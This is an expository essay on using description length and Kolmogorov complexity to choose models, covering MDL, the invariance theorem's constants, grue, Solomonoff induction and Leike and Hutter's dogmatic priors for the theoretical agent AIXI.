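# Description length as a reason for choosing an AI model

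## What is a description length, and how is it used to choose a model?

A description length is the number of bits needed to write something down so that a given decoder can recover it exactly. The decoder is a fixed procedure, agreed on in advance by sender and receiver, for turning bits back into the thing described, which may be a table of measurements, a text, a formula or a trained neural network. Statisticians and computer scientists use description lengths to compare models, following Occam's razor, the rule that the simpler of two explanations is preferable when both fit the facts equally well. Measuring simplicity in bits also lets them weigh it against fit, so a model that fits slightly better but takes many more bits to describe can be rejected.

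Some penalty for complexity is necessary because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit anything, including noise, and then fail on new data from the same source, which is called overfitting. Nannen (2010), in *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length*, fitted polynomials of rising degree to 300 noisy points from a smooth curve and tested each polynomial on 3,000 new points. The mean squared error on the new points fell from 18 for a flat line to 2.7 at degree 43, then rose steeply and was soon far above 18. The fit to the original 300 points kept improving throughout, so it cannot be used to choose the degree.

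### Codes and probabilities

Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, encodes three symbols a, b and c as 0, 10 and 11. This is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver reading the bits from left to right always knows where each codeword ends. If c were encoded as 01 instead, the code would no longer be a prefix code, and 010 could mean either a followed by b or c followed by a.

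Short codewords are in limited supply. Suppose someone feeds the decoder the results of tossing a fair coin. The tosses will open with one particular codeword of L bits with probability $2^{-L}$. In a prefix code they cannot open with two different codewords at once, so these probabilities belong to events that exclude each other, and their sum cannot exceed 1:

$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1$$

This is the Kraft inequality. The code for a, b and c reaches the inequality's upper limit, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, some prefix code has exactly those lengths.

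A code length of L bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L}$. Conversely, any probability distribution P yields a prefix code in which the outcome x takes $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits, rounded up. An outcome with probability 1/1024 gets 10 bits, and each bit removed from a code length doubles the corresponding probability. If the data come from P, no other code is shorter on average. The correspondence is only arithmetic, and Grünwald stresses that using a code does not amount to claiming that the matching distribution produced the data.

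Compression is also informative because the number of short codewords is limited. No code can shorten more than about one in $2^k$ of all strings of a given length by more than k bits. For random data, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is therefore less than one in a million. This assumes that the code was chosen before the data were seen, because anyone who has seen the data can write a code that gives them the one-bit codeword 1.

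### A two-part code, worked through

The simplest way to apply this to models is the two-part code. The message first states a hypothesis H and then states the data D with the help of H. The rule is to choose the hypothesis that makes the sum smallest:

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

Suppose someone hangs equal weights on a spring, from none to seven, and measures its length each time to the nearest millimetre. The receiver already knows how many weights go with each reading, so only the eight lengths need to be sent. A plain list of them takes 64 bits, at 8 bits per length.

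Now suppose the two sides agree on a decoder for polynomials. The message starts with 3 bits for the degree, from 0 to 7. Each coefficient follows as a whole number between −128 and 127, in 8 bits. The message ends with the residuals, which are the differences between the readings and the polynomial's values. A residual of 0 is encoded as 0. A residual of m millimetres in either direction is encoded as a 1, a bit for the sign, and then m − 1 ones followed by a zero. This takes m + 2 bits, so a residual of 1 millimetre takes 3 bits. These codeword lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality with equality. The code gives a residual of 0 a probability of 1/2, and the probability of a residual of a given size halves with each additional millimetre.

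The straight line 20 + 5x, where x is the number of weights, does well on these readings:

| Weights | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length read (mm) | 20 | 26 | 29 | 35 | 42 | 45 | 49 | 55 |
| Line 20 + 5x | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Residual | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bits for the residual | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The residuals add up to 17 bits. A polynomial of degree 7 can do better on that count, because some such polynomial passes through any eight points. Here it is

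$$20 + 6x - 3\tbinom{x}{2} + 6\tbinom{x}{3} - 8\tbinom{x}{4} + 5\tbinom{x}{5} + 8\tbinom{x}{6} - 35\tbinom{x}{7}$$

where $\tbinom{x}{2}$ stands for x(x−1)/2, $\tbinom{x}{3}$ for x(x−1)(x−2)/6, and so on. Written this way the polynomial needs only whole-number coefficients, which keeps it as cheap as the line, coefficient for coefficient. Every residual is 0.

| Hypothesis | Degree | Coefficients | Residuals | Total bits |
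|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 35 mm | 3 | 8 | 96 | 107 |
| Straight line | 3 | 16 | 17 | 36 |
| Degree-7 polynomial | 3 | 64 | 8 | 75 |

The line easily gives the shortest description. The degree-7 curve's description is 11 bits longer than the plain list because it replaces eight readings with eight coefficients and adds overhead. No polynomial of intermediate degree beats the line. A quadratic takes 27 bits before any residuals, and because no quadratic passes through all eight readings, its residuals need at least 10 bits more. The line's description is 39 bits shorter than the curve's, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 550 billion in the line's favour. For an eighth weight, the line predicts a length of 60 millimetres, while the curve predicts −16 millimetres.

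This result may depend on the code as well as the spring. The length of the second part of the message, which describes the data given the hypothesis, is well justified. Grünwald argues that for a hypothesis which assigns probabilities to data, $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$ is the only reasonable choice for this length, because other choices can lead the method to a wrong hypothesis even with unlimited data. The length of the first part, which describes the hypothesis, is less well justified. Eight bits per coefficient was a round number. A better-motivated choice is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits per parameter, where n is the number of data points. The sampling error in a parameter typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so digits finer than that would only record noise.

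With eight readings, the formula gives 1.5 bits per coefficient. Using that figure instead of 8 bits makes the line and the curve tie at 23 bits. No decoder could rebuild the curve from so few bits, because the formula is an approximation for large samples and leaves out a constant. Nannen reports that it gave rather poor results on small samples. For a wide variety of model families, if one of the hypotheses did generate the data, any fixed code for hypotheses will lead to it given enough data, but how much is enough depends on the code.

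### Minimum description length and minimum message length

Jorma Rissanen published the two-part criterion in 1978 and gave the approach its name, minimum description length (MDL), as Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, recount. Ten years earlier Chris Wallace and his colleague Boulton had started work on minimum message length, which likewise adds the cost of stating the model to the cost of stating the data. In practice the two methods resemble each other closely. They differ over where the code comes from. Wallace's approach is Bayesian: the user first sets down a prior, a distribution expressing beliefs about what produced the data, and the code lengths follow from it. Rissanen did not want to assume that any model under comparison had produced the data, and looked for codes that one could defend without that belief, typically because they do well in the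 worst case over all possible data. Wallace's messages also state the parameters outright, whereas Rissanen moved on to one-part codes, which encode the data with the help of a whole family of models and never name a single member. (Prequential codes, which learn from the earlier data as they go, are one kind.)

The best-known one-part code adds a penalty for a family's flexibility, called its complexity. The complexity is the logarithm of a sum over every data set that could have occurred, where each data set contributes the highest probability that any member of the family gives it. The code length is the length under the best-fitting member plus the complexity. If a coin gives 510 heads in 1,000 tosses, a code for a fair coin takes 1,000 bits. The best-fitting biased coin takes 999.7 bits, but the family of all biased coins has a complexity of about 5 bits, which brings its total to about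 1,005 bits, so the fair coin is chosen.

This measure of complexity depends on more than the number of parameters. Grünwald describes two laws from psychophysics, Stevens's and Fechner's, that relate the strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels. Each has two free parameters. When researchers generated samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to them, Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of the trials, even though it hadn't produced the data. Stevens's law can fit more patterns, so its complexity is higher.

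In Grünwald's view, this removes the arbitrariness of the two-part code, at least when comparing a finite number of well-behaved families. But for most families over unbounded data, including the ordinary bell curve with an unknown mean, the sum is infinite. Grünwald and Roos fix this with a weighting over the parameters, which they call a luckiness function. The user has to choose that function, so the method still leaves some choices free, though fewer than before.

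### Programs as descriptions

Polynomials can express only some regularities. The most general decoder is a universal machine, a computer that can imitate every other computer when given a suitable program. Fix one such machine as the reference machine U. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is then the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt:

$$K(x) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

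In the standard version of Kolmogorov complexity, the programs form a prefix code, so each halting program marks its own end. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives typical examples. A string of n ones, or the first n binary digits of π, has a complexity that grows only like log n, because a fixed program can generate the string given n. The record of n tosses of a fair coin almost always has a complexity of about n. Using a different universal machine would change these values by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, but that constant may be large.

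Upper bounds on K(x) are easy to find. The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound, and so is the length of a compressed copy of x plus the length of the decompressor. A systematic search can run all programs side by side, one step of each in turn, and record the length of each program that prints x and halts. The shortest recorded length eventually reaches K(x), but in general nobody can tell when it has. Shorter programs may still be running, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can decide whether a program will ever halt.

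No program can compute K exactly for every string. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this by supposing that one could. Another program could then take a number m, go through the whole numbers in order, and print the first whose complexity is at least m. This program has some fixed length c, and writing m in a prefix code takes at most about $2\log_2 m$ bits, so the printed number would have a description of only $c + 2\log_2 m$ bits. For large m this is less than m, which is a contradiction. If c were 1,000 bits, m = 1,100 would be large enough. Most strings are close to incompressible, but a related argument shows that any sound system of mathematical proof can prove this of only finitely many strings. A short description of a model therefore establishes an upper bound on its complexity, but someone who reports that a model has no short description has usually established only that they did not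 find one.

Ray Solomonoff, who arrived at the idea before Kolmogorov, wanted it for prediction. Bayes's rule specifies how to revise the probabilities of hypotheses when data come in, but not which probabilities to start from. Solomonoff induction starts by giving every program a weight of 2 to the minus its length, discards the programs whose output contradicts the data, and uses the weights of the rest to predict what comes next. If only two programs survived, one of 10 bits predicting a 0 and one of 13 bits predicting a 1, the 0 would get a probability of 8/9. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) say this reconciles two old principles, Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that agrees with the observations and Occam's preference for the simplest. They think one can argue that it solves the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference.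 It can't be computed, for the same reason that K can't. Nannen shows that a related method, which gives each model m a prior probability of $2^{-K(m)}$ and keeps only the most probable model after seeing the data, minimizes $K(m) - \log_2 P(D \mid m)$, the length of a two-part code.

### Three things "justified" can mean

Anyone who justifies choosing a model by its short description is making at least one of three claims: that the model will predict well on new data of the same kind, that it is closer to the truth about whatever produced the data, or that people can rely on it in conditions that differ from those in which the data arose.

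An example adapted from Grünwald separates the three claims. Suppose the true law is the exponential function $e^x$, the data are noisy and come only from x between −1 and 1, and the candidate models are polynomials. With more data, MDL selects polynomials of higher degree, which approximate the exponential more closely over that range, so the claim about prediction holds there. Yet every polynomial it selects is false, because the exponential is not a polynomial. The agreement also breaks down outside the range. The cubic $1 + x + x^2/2 + x^3/6$ stays within about 0.05 of the exponential between −1 and 1, but at x = 10 it gives roughly 228, where the true value is about 22,000.

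People who use description lengths disagree about what they are claiming. Nannen describes Solomonoff's prior as a modern version of the principle that the simplest explanation is the most likely to be true. Grünwald rejects that reading for MDL. He regards preferring simple models when data are scarce as a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. It can be clever even when the world is very complex, because a small sample is not enough to identify a complex model.

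Nannen also distinguishes finding the original model from predicting well, and offers an experiment as evidence. When fitted to 100 noisy points from a degree-4 polynomial, a degree-8 polynomial had an error of 1.04 on fresh data and a degree-4 polynomial had an error of 3.4. The distinction is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because ordinary least squares should give a degree-4 fit an error of about 1.05 under those conditions. Something other than the choice of degree probably affected the result.

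Reliability in new conditions is the hardest to establish. Both hypotheses about the spring would fail with a thousand weights on it. The line predicts a length of five metres, but a real spring would have stretched out of shape or snapped long before that. The eight readings provide no evidence about where this would happen. Someone who knows how springs work can explain why the line holds and roughly where it stops holding, which the bit count leaves out. Nobody can do this for an opaque model, which is one whose behaviour people can observe but whose internal workings they cannot follow. Large neural networks are the main example. An opaque model's length, or at least an upper bound on it, is one of the few things people can measure without understanding how the model works, which is much of the appeal of using length as a reason for trust.

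But a description's length always depends on the decoder. In the spring example, the two sides could agree on a different decoder, in which an opening 0 means the degree-7 curve and an opening 1 means the rest of the message is in the old format. This is a valid prefix code, and with it the curve and its residuals take 9 bits and the line takes 37. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that the same is true of programs, because for any string there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They regard this as a nuisance confined to contrived machines. Whether they are right matters, because if a change of decoder can reverse the ranking of two models, it is not obvious that a short description can justify any of the three claims.

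## How much does a description length depend on the decoder?

By the invariance theorem, an object's Kolmogorov complexity differs between any two universal machines by at most a constant. People usually cite this theorem to answer the worry that description lengths are arbitrary, but the constant can be larger than the difference in description length between the two models being compared.

### The invariance theorem

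Let U and V be two universal machines. Because U can imitate any other computer, some program makes it behave like V. Programmers call such a program an interpreter. Now take any object x, and let p be the shortest program that makes V print x. Put the interpreter in front of p and give the combined string to U. The interpreter reads p just as V would, and U prints x. The combined string is therefore a program for x on U, and the shortest such program cannot be longer:

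$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c_{V \to U}$$

Here $c_{V \to U}$ is the length of the interpreter that runs V's programs on U. The interpreter does not depend on x, so the constant is the same for every object. An interpreter that runs U's programs on V gives the same inequality with U and V swapped and the constant $c_{U \to V}$. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than the larger constant. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin obtained the result independently between 1964 and 1966, Solomonoff by an informal argument.

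The constant has a simple form in Bédard's proof in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025). Bédard numbers all the Turing machines (Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer). The universal machine reads the number of the machine it should imitate, followed by a program for that machine. The encoding must also mark where the number ends, so an ℓ-bit number takes 2ℓ + 1 bits to write, and the constant equals this length.

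The proof works only if U accepts p unchanged. Bédard mentions a universal machine for which the proof fails, because the machine reads the program in unary, as a row of ones. A 20-bit program becomes more than a million ones. The machine can still compute anything computable, but no fixed constant bounds the extra length. The theorem also doesn't cover decoders that are not universal. The polynomial decoder in the spring example cannot run an interpreter, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about how its lengths compare with another decoder's.

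### Choosing the machine before or after the object

Suppose two people each pick a universal machine, and the larger of the two constants for translating between the machines is 100,000 bits. If both measure the complexity of the same growing sequence, their results after n symbols differ by at most 100,000/n bits per symbol. This limit is 100 bits per symbol after a thousand symbols, which is too loose to guarantee any meaningful agreement, but it falls to 0.0001 after a billion.

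Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the choice of machine doesn't matter in this precise sense only if both people commit to their machines before the sequence grows. He writes that if someone starts with a particular sequence and then chooses the machines, the difference between the two complexities "can be literally anything".

The models being compared are particular objects, such as a formula or a trained network, with fixed lengths, so a constant difference between decoders doesn't become negligible as it would for ever-longer objects. With enough data, the second part of a two-part code outweighs any constant in the first, but that helps only if the competing models fit the data differently. If they fit equally well, the choice depends on the lengths of the models, which don't grow with the data.

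Even for growing sequences, agreement between machines on complexity per symbol can mean very little. The complexity of the first n binary digits of π grows only like log n, so the complexity per symbol goes to zero on every machine. But if two machines differed by a constant 1,000 bits in total complexity, that difference would exceed log n until n reached $2^{1000}$, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

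The theorem also does not specify the size of the constant. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) notes that it can be arbitrarily large in practice, so nobody can tell from the theorem alone how long a sequence has to be before the choice of machine stops mattering. Kolmogorov expected estimates from "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, but he did not prove it. Even hundreds of bits make a large difference when lengths are converted to probabilities. A shift of 300 bits changes a weight of $2^{-L}$ by a factor of about $10^{90}$.

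### A machine made to order

Anyone can build a machine that gives a chosen object a short description. Toss a coin a million times and call the record s. On an ordinary reference machine U, the shortest program for s almost certainly takes about a million bits. Now define a new machine V with two rules:

- On input 0, V prints s and halts.
- On input 1p, V runs the program p on U.

V is universal because the second rule lets it compute everything that U can. Its programs form a prefix code if U's do. The complexity of s on V is 1 bit, and the complexity of every other object is at most 1 bit higher on V than on U.

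All of this is consistent with the invariance theorem. An interpreter that runs V's programs on U has to contain s, so it is about a million bits long. The inequality $K_U(s) \le K_V(s) + c_{V \to U}$ holds because the constant includes that length. In the other direction the constant is one bit. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, describe a machine of this kind and credit the idea to the philosopher Kevin Kelly. In their version, a very short program starts a long one that the designer has "buried" in the machine. The alternative decoder for the spring used the same method on a smaller scale.

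A designer can also make a simple object look complex. For example, a machine could run p on U when its input is 0p, but loop forever if the result is a thousand zeros. To get the thousand zeros, the input must be a 1, then a fixed password of a million bits, and then p. This machine is still universal, and every other object needs only one extra bit, but the thousand zeros now have a complexity of more than a million. Delahaye and Zenil mention a similar case, a machine that hardly ever prints rows of zeros, and call the result counterintuitive. They would like to exclude such artificial constructions, which requires defining a natural machine.

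The million bits of s could be the stored parameters of an opaque model. The model's description length on V would then be one bit, even though nobody has learned anything about how the model behaves.

### When a ranking is safe

A machine does not need to be that extreme to reverse a ranking. Suppose two models have these description lengths:

| | Bits on U | Bits on V | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
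| Model A | 10,000 | 11,500 | +1,500 |
| Model B | 10,400 | 9,900 | −500 |
| Shorter model | A, by 400 | B, by 1,600 | |

A's weight is $2^{400}$ times B's on U, but B's weight is $2^{1600}$ times A's on V. By the theorem, this is possible only if the interpreter that runs U's programs on V has at least 1,500 bits and the one that runs V's programs on U has at least 500. Both minimums are small, since 1,500 bits is fewer than 200 characters of program text at eight bits per character.

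The theorem does protect a large enough gap. Suppose A is shorter on U. When the machine changes from U to V, the worst that can happen to A is that its length rises by the full constant $c_{U \to V}$. The worst that can happen to its lead from B's side is that B's length falls by the full constant $c_{V \to U}$:

$$K_V(A) \le K_U(A) + c_{U \to V}$$

$$K_V(B) \ge K_U(B) - c_{V \to U}$$

Subtracting one line from the other gives

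$$K_V(B) - K_V(A) \ge \big(K_U(B) - K_U(A)\big) - \big(c_{U \to V} + c_{V \to U}\big)$$

A is therefore certain to stay ahead on V if its lead on U exceeds the sum of the two constants. In the example, that sum is at least 2,000 bits and the lead is 400. If Kolmogorov's hope came true and both constants were 300 bits, A would need a lead of more than 600 bits. A smaller lead may survive, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

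The condition applies to one alternative machine at a time. No lead is large enough to hold on every machine, because the constants have no upper limit. Delahaye and Zenil note that whenever one string is simpler than another, someone can construct a universal machine that reverses the order.

A change of decoder can reverse the ranking of two models if the lead is small compared with the constants, however long the models are. Two models of a billion bits each that differ by 400 bits are just as open to a reversal as A and B, even though a few thousand bits are a tiny fraction of their length.

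### Why short objects are hit hardest

Short strings can't differ much in complexity. Any string of n bits has a program that amounts to "print the following", so its complexity is at most n plus a small overhead for the command and the length, and two such strings can't differ by more than that. If the two interpreters together are longer than n plus the overhead, no difference between n-bit strings is large enough to guarantee that both decoders rank them the same way.

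Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013) give examples of 40-bit strings in *LT²C²*. In a typical programming language, a program that prints alternating 0s and 1s takes 26 characters, and one that spells out a patternless string takes 48. A large share of the 26 characters goes to the words for printing and repeating, so a language with different words would give different lengths. This hardly matters for long sequences, but for short ones they call the dependence on the machine a "fundamental problem". The dependence also matters for the spring, because the straight line beat the degree-7 curve by 39 bits, and any realistic pair of interpreters would take more than that.

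Romano and colleagues wanted to measure the patterns people produce when they try to be random. A universal machine was an unsuitable decoder because it gives short descriptions to sequences such as the binary digits of π, in which no person sees any regularity. So they wrote a small language, LT²C², whose programs can only print a bit or repeat a piece of the program a stated number of times.

In one experiment, 38 students and graduates with programming experience tried to type random sequences of 120 left and right arrows. Their sequences had an average complexity of 48.4 in LT²C², lower than the averages of 53.0 for sequences from a standard random number generator and 53.9 for sequences from atmospheric noise.

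For long sequences, a universal machine would presumably reverse that order. The generator is a short program, so any amount of its output has a short description, consisting of the program and its starting value. The patterns in the human sequences were weaker. A predictor built on LT²C² guessed the next key correctly 56% of the time, or 58% after it was fitted to each person, so a long human sequence would probably still need a long description. LT²C² captures the kind of regularities people produce, while a universal machine also captures the workings of the generator. Both measurements are reasonable, and which regularities matter depends on what the measurement is for.

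### Grue

The same difficulty arises in ordinary language. Scientific American's *The Strange Story of the Algorithm Meant to Solve Life, the Universe* gives the example of a number that one can describe either as a run of digits starting at the 40,122,575th decimal place of π or as the date of Kolmogorov's birth, 25 April 1903. People will probably disagree about which description is simpler, because those who already know the date can use a shorter description than those who don't.

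The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its classic form in the 1950s. An object is *grue* if it is green and examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before 2050. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but under the second, emeralds first examined from 2050 onward are blue rather than green.

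Whether "grue" has a longer definition than "green" depends on the vocabulary one starts with, which serves as the decoder. For someone who starts with "green" and "blue", "grue" is the more complicated word because its definition mentions a date. Goodman showed that this can be reversed by adding a companion word, *bleen*, for objects that are blue and examined before 2050, or green and not examined before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise, so the definition of "green" would mention the date.

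The safety condition shows why translating between the vocabularies doesn't help. If defining a colour word from one vocabulary in terms of the other takes 200 bits, the green hypothesis is 200 bits shorter than the grue hypothesis in English and 200 bits longer in the other language. Translating takes at least 200 bits in each direction, so the two constants add up to at least 400 bits, twice the lead. A longer definition doesn't change this, because the lead and the constants grow together.

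A person can see at a glance that a stone is green, but needs a calendar to know that it is grue. This may well be a good reason to prefer "green", but it depends on how human eyes work, not on the length of definitions. Goodman's own solution didn't rely on length either. He preferred words with a long record of use in past predictions.

### What happens to predictions

The choice of decoder can directly affect a prediction. Suppose a machine prints a thousand zeros and then ones forever when its input is 0, and runs program p on U when its input is 1p. The first output is a binary version of grue. Solomonoff induction on this machine gives the one-bit program a weight of 1/2. If the shortest program for endless zeros takes 20 bits on U, it takes 21 on the new machine and has a weight of $2^{-21}$. If we ignore all other programs, the odds after a thousand zeros are about a million to one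 that the next symbol is a 1.

If the next symbol is another 0, the one-bit program is ruled out, and from then on the predictions are exactly those of U. The bad machine has caused one mistake. Solomonoff induction also recovers in general. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall that when it predicts a sequence that some program generates, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Using a different machine changes the complexity, and therefore the limit on errors, by at most a constant.

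That is an advantage of prediction over ranking, since new data correct a bad choice of machine. But the constant can again be large. Leike and Hutter note that if the machine has no program shorter than m bits for a sequence, nothing guarantees fewer than m errors. Good predictions are therefore not guaranteed within the first m symbols.

There are limits in the long run too. When the data come from a source with computable probabilities, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one, whichever machine one uses. Yet for any two versions of Solomonoff induction, Sterkenburg reports, some individual sequences exist on which their predictions never come together. And a version that someone can actually run, with a limit on computing steps for example, loses the guarantee of convergence. Sterkenburg adds that for any computable prediction method whatever, one can choose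 a universal machine and a limit under which that method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. (This is part of his wider case against founding Occam's razor on Solomonoff induction.)

### What happens to actions

A predictor can recover from a bad choice of machine only because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, and Leike and Hutter prove that a bad choice of machine can permanently harm the agent.

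Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined by extending Solomonoff induction to actions. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history, and its value is its expected reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI gives every computable environment a positive weight, larger for environments with shorter programs, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward under the weighted combination. Leike and Hutter call this combination a universal mixture and write it ξ. The mixture depends on the reference machine.

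The argument starts from a lemma about mixing. Take a universal mixture ξ and any one environment ρ, and form

$$\xi' = q\,\xi + q'\rho$$

where q is positive, q′ is not negative and the two add up to at most 1. Every environment still has a positive weight, and the weights still add up to at most 1. So ξ′ is a universal mixture as well. This is the made-to-order machine in another form. One may put 99% of the weight on a single environment of one's choice and still satisfy the definition.

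Now choose any computable policy π, sensible or not, and build an environment ν around it. As long as the agent acts as π would, ν behaves exactly like ξ. At the first action that departs from π, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Then choose a small number ε and mix:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

They call this the dogmatic prior, because the agent keeps following π for fear of hell. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything that happens, so experience leaves their shares of the total weight at 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ.

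It remains to compare the agent's options. If it continues with π, its expected reward under ξ′ is the same as under ξ. If it departs from π, ν contributes nothing, and ξ contributes at most its share times the maximum reward of 1:

$$\text{value of departing} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

According to the theorem on the dogmatic prior, the next action of a policy π is the only optimal one whenever the expected reward of following π is above ε.

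With ε = 0.01, ν has 99% of the weight. Let π be the policy of sitting still, with an expected reward of 0.02, and suppose that under the old mixture ξ, pressing a button would certainly bring the full reward of 1 from then on. Under ξ′, pressing the button has an expected reward of only 0.0099, so AIXI sits still. Because it never presses the button, it never receives the evidence that hell exists only in the prior. It would depart from π only if the expected reward of sitting still fell to about 0.01 or below.

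One corollary of the theorem is that for any computable policy π, there is a universal mixture with which AIXI does almost exactly as well, or as badly, as π in every environment. To prove this, Leike and Hutter choose a number of steps k so large that the rewards after step k barely count. Only finitely many histories fit into k steps, and following π has a positive expected reward after each of them. They set ε below the smallest of these expected rewards, so by the theorem AIXI follows π for all k steps. Another corollary is that if the agent has a finite lifetime, any policy, computable or not, is the only optimal one for the agent's whole life under some universal mixture.

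Hutter and Shane Legg proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal mixture. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own mixture. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different mixture. They also show that any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some measure of this type.

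The failure also occurs in tasks that look easy. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets every third bit right. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow π, even though a coin toss would do better. If the task is to choose among several slot machines, such a prior can make AIXI play any one of them forever, as long as that machine pays something.

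In another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, every program begins with a string of m bits, which the machine uses to scramble the agent's first m actions before they reach the environment. All strings of that length are equally likely, so every action has the same prospects, and an agent that lives for m steps has no reason to prefer one action to another. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and that the construction stops working if the agent lives longer than the designer assumed.

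These results are all existence proofs that use priors designed to cause failure, so they don't show how common such failures would be among machines that people might actually choose. Some agents can also avoid these failures. An agent that cares only about the next reward does learn to predict, because no threat about the future can influence it. Adding deliberate exploration makes an agent's average performance approach the optimum whichever machine it starts from, but the agent must then try actions that it has good reason to consider very harmful or dangerous.

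Leike and Hutter hope their bad examples will guide the search for a natural machine. They discuss a proposal to accept a machine only if short interpreters connect it with a reference machine in both directions, but object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Their figures suggest that the test could also accept a bad machine. For the dogmatic prior, running the old machine's programs on the new one takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The interpreter for the opposite direction needs little more than a description of the old machine, the policy π and ε. If π is as simple as doing nothing, both interpreters are short. Every object then has nearly the same complexity on both machines, but the agent that uses the new one still does nothing.

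## Is there a right reference machine, or a way to make the choice harmless?

Nobody has found a universal machine that everyone ought to use, and there is an argument that nobody can. Other proposals try to make the choice of machine matter less, for example by averaging over machines or by collecting enough data to outweigh it. All of them replace this choice with another, though some leave less to choose than others.

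### Ranking machines by how hard they are to imitate

The machine built around a record of a million coin tosses looks unnatural, perhaps because it needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine U, while U needs about a million bits to imitate it. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to use this asymmetry to rank machines without starting from any reference machine.

His method is a random walk over the universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads one random bit of input. The walk then moves to the machine that behaves as the current one would after reading that bit, and that treats whatever follows as its whole input. If one of the two bits would lead to a non-universal machine, the walk takes the other. On the made-to-order machine, for example, a 0 leads to a machine that can only print the coin tosses, so the walk takes the 1 and arrives at U. To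 get back, it would have to randomly draw an input that spells out the tosses, so it would presumably spend far more time at U than at the made-to-order machine.

If each machine had a fixed long-run share of the walk's time, regardless of where the walk started, these shares, called a stationary distribution, could serve as natural weights. Müller wanted to use them to average each string's probability over all universal machines, which would give a complexity with no arbitrary constant.

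He proves that no stationary distribution exists. The proof uses a chain of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. The machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If all of them are 0, what remains is U, and otherwise it is the next machine in the chain. Every machine in the chain is universal, because a row of zeros always leads to U. But the walk becomes less and less likely to leave the chain. The probability is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃, so the probability of never leaving is

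$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{8}\right)\cdots \approx 0.289$$

So a walk that starts at M₁ has at least a 29% chance of never returning to it. Since the walk can also get from any universal machine to any other, it eventually leaves every machine for good, and every long-run share is zero. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because it mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

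On a smaller class of machines, the walk can settle into a stable distribution. One such class contains machines altered to switch to behaving like U whenever a short reset string appears in their input. Wherever the walk is, the next few bits may be the reset string, so it keeps returning to one particular machine. With an 8-bit reset string, the walk spends at least 1/256 of its time at that machine. But someone had to choose the reset string and U, and making every machine reset to the same one builds a reference machine into the class.

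Averaging over such a class removes some quirks of single machines. If the class contains, for every machine, a version with the zeros and ones of its output swapped, then 10111 and 01000 get the same probability. It is less clear whether the weights also penalize unnatural machines. Müller proves that a machine D can be at most $2^k$ times as likely as a machine C, where k is the length of the shortest input that makes D imitate C. If the made-to-order machine and U both belonged to the class, k would be 1, so the bound would guarantee only that the made-to-order machine is at most twice as likely as U.

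### The renaming argument

Müller has a general argument against singling out one of these smaller classes as the natural one. If a class has a stationary distribution, the outputs of all its machines can be renamed by a computable rule that never gives two strings the same name. For example, the rule could swap the record of coin tosses with a row of a million zeros and leave all other strings alone. The machines imitate one another exactly as before, so the renamed class also has a stationary distribution. With the example swap, the coin tosses now have the probability that the zeros had in the original class. The walk doesn't show which of the two classes is the natural one.

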